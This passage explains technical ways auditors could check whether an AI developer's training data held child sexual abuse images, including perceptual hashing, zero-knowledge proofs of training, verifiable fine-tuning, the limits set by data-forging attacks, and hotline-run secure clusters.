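Most developers probably don't want to train on abuse images, so the more useful feature for them is a permanent record of the data. When new hashes are added to a list, an auditor could use the record to check whether the matching images were in the training set. But Liu and Sharma's fingerprints identify exact pieces of data, so this check would miss a resized copy, as an MD5 search does. Storing a perceptual hash of every image in the same record would help. Liu and Sharma tested their system only on language models.

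Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a calculation is correct while keeping its inputs secret, could provide stronger guarantees. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, *ZkAudit*. The developer first commits to the dataset and the finished model, which fixes both without revealing them, and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data. In principle, that calculation could count the training images whose perceptual hashes fall within a chosen distance of a listed hash.

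The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe proving the full training process as computationally impractical for large language models. They instead prove how well a finished model predicts passages that an auditor has chosen. Their benchmarks put the main calculations at 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long its training took. But the auditor learns only the model's score on those passages, which is not enough to determine what was in the training set.

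Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is easier to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that some methods change only a small added component. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links this kind of proof to rules about where the data came from. These proofs don't cover the original model's training data, which is where most scraped web images would be.

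Even a flawless proof applies only to the dataset the developer commits to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes cases in which the developer forges that dataset. Earlier schemes that relied on saved checkpoints had a related weakness. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery could make a model appear both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples. Choi and colleagues' rule about the order of the data is meant to prevent this.

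Their method has another problem in checks for CSAM, because an auditor who received the full training set might also receive illegal images. They suggest the developer could disclose only hashes of the data and the model, and supply the full files on a secure cluster that both sides trust. If a hotline ran the cluster, its analysts could scan the files against their own lists and lawfully review any matches.
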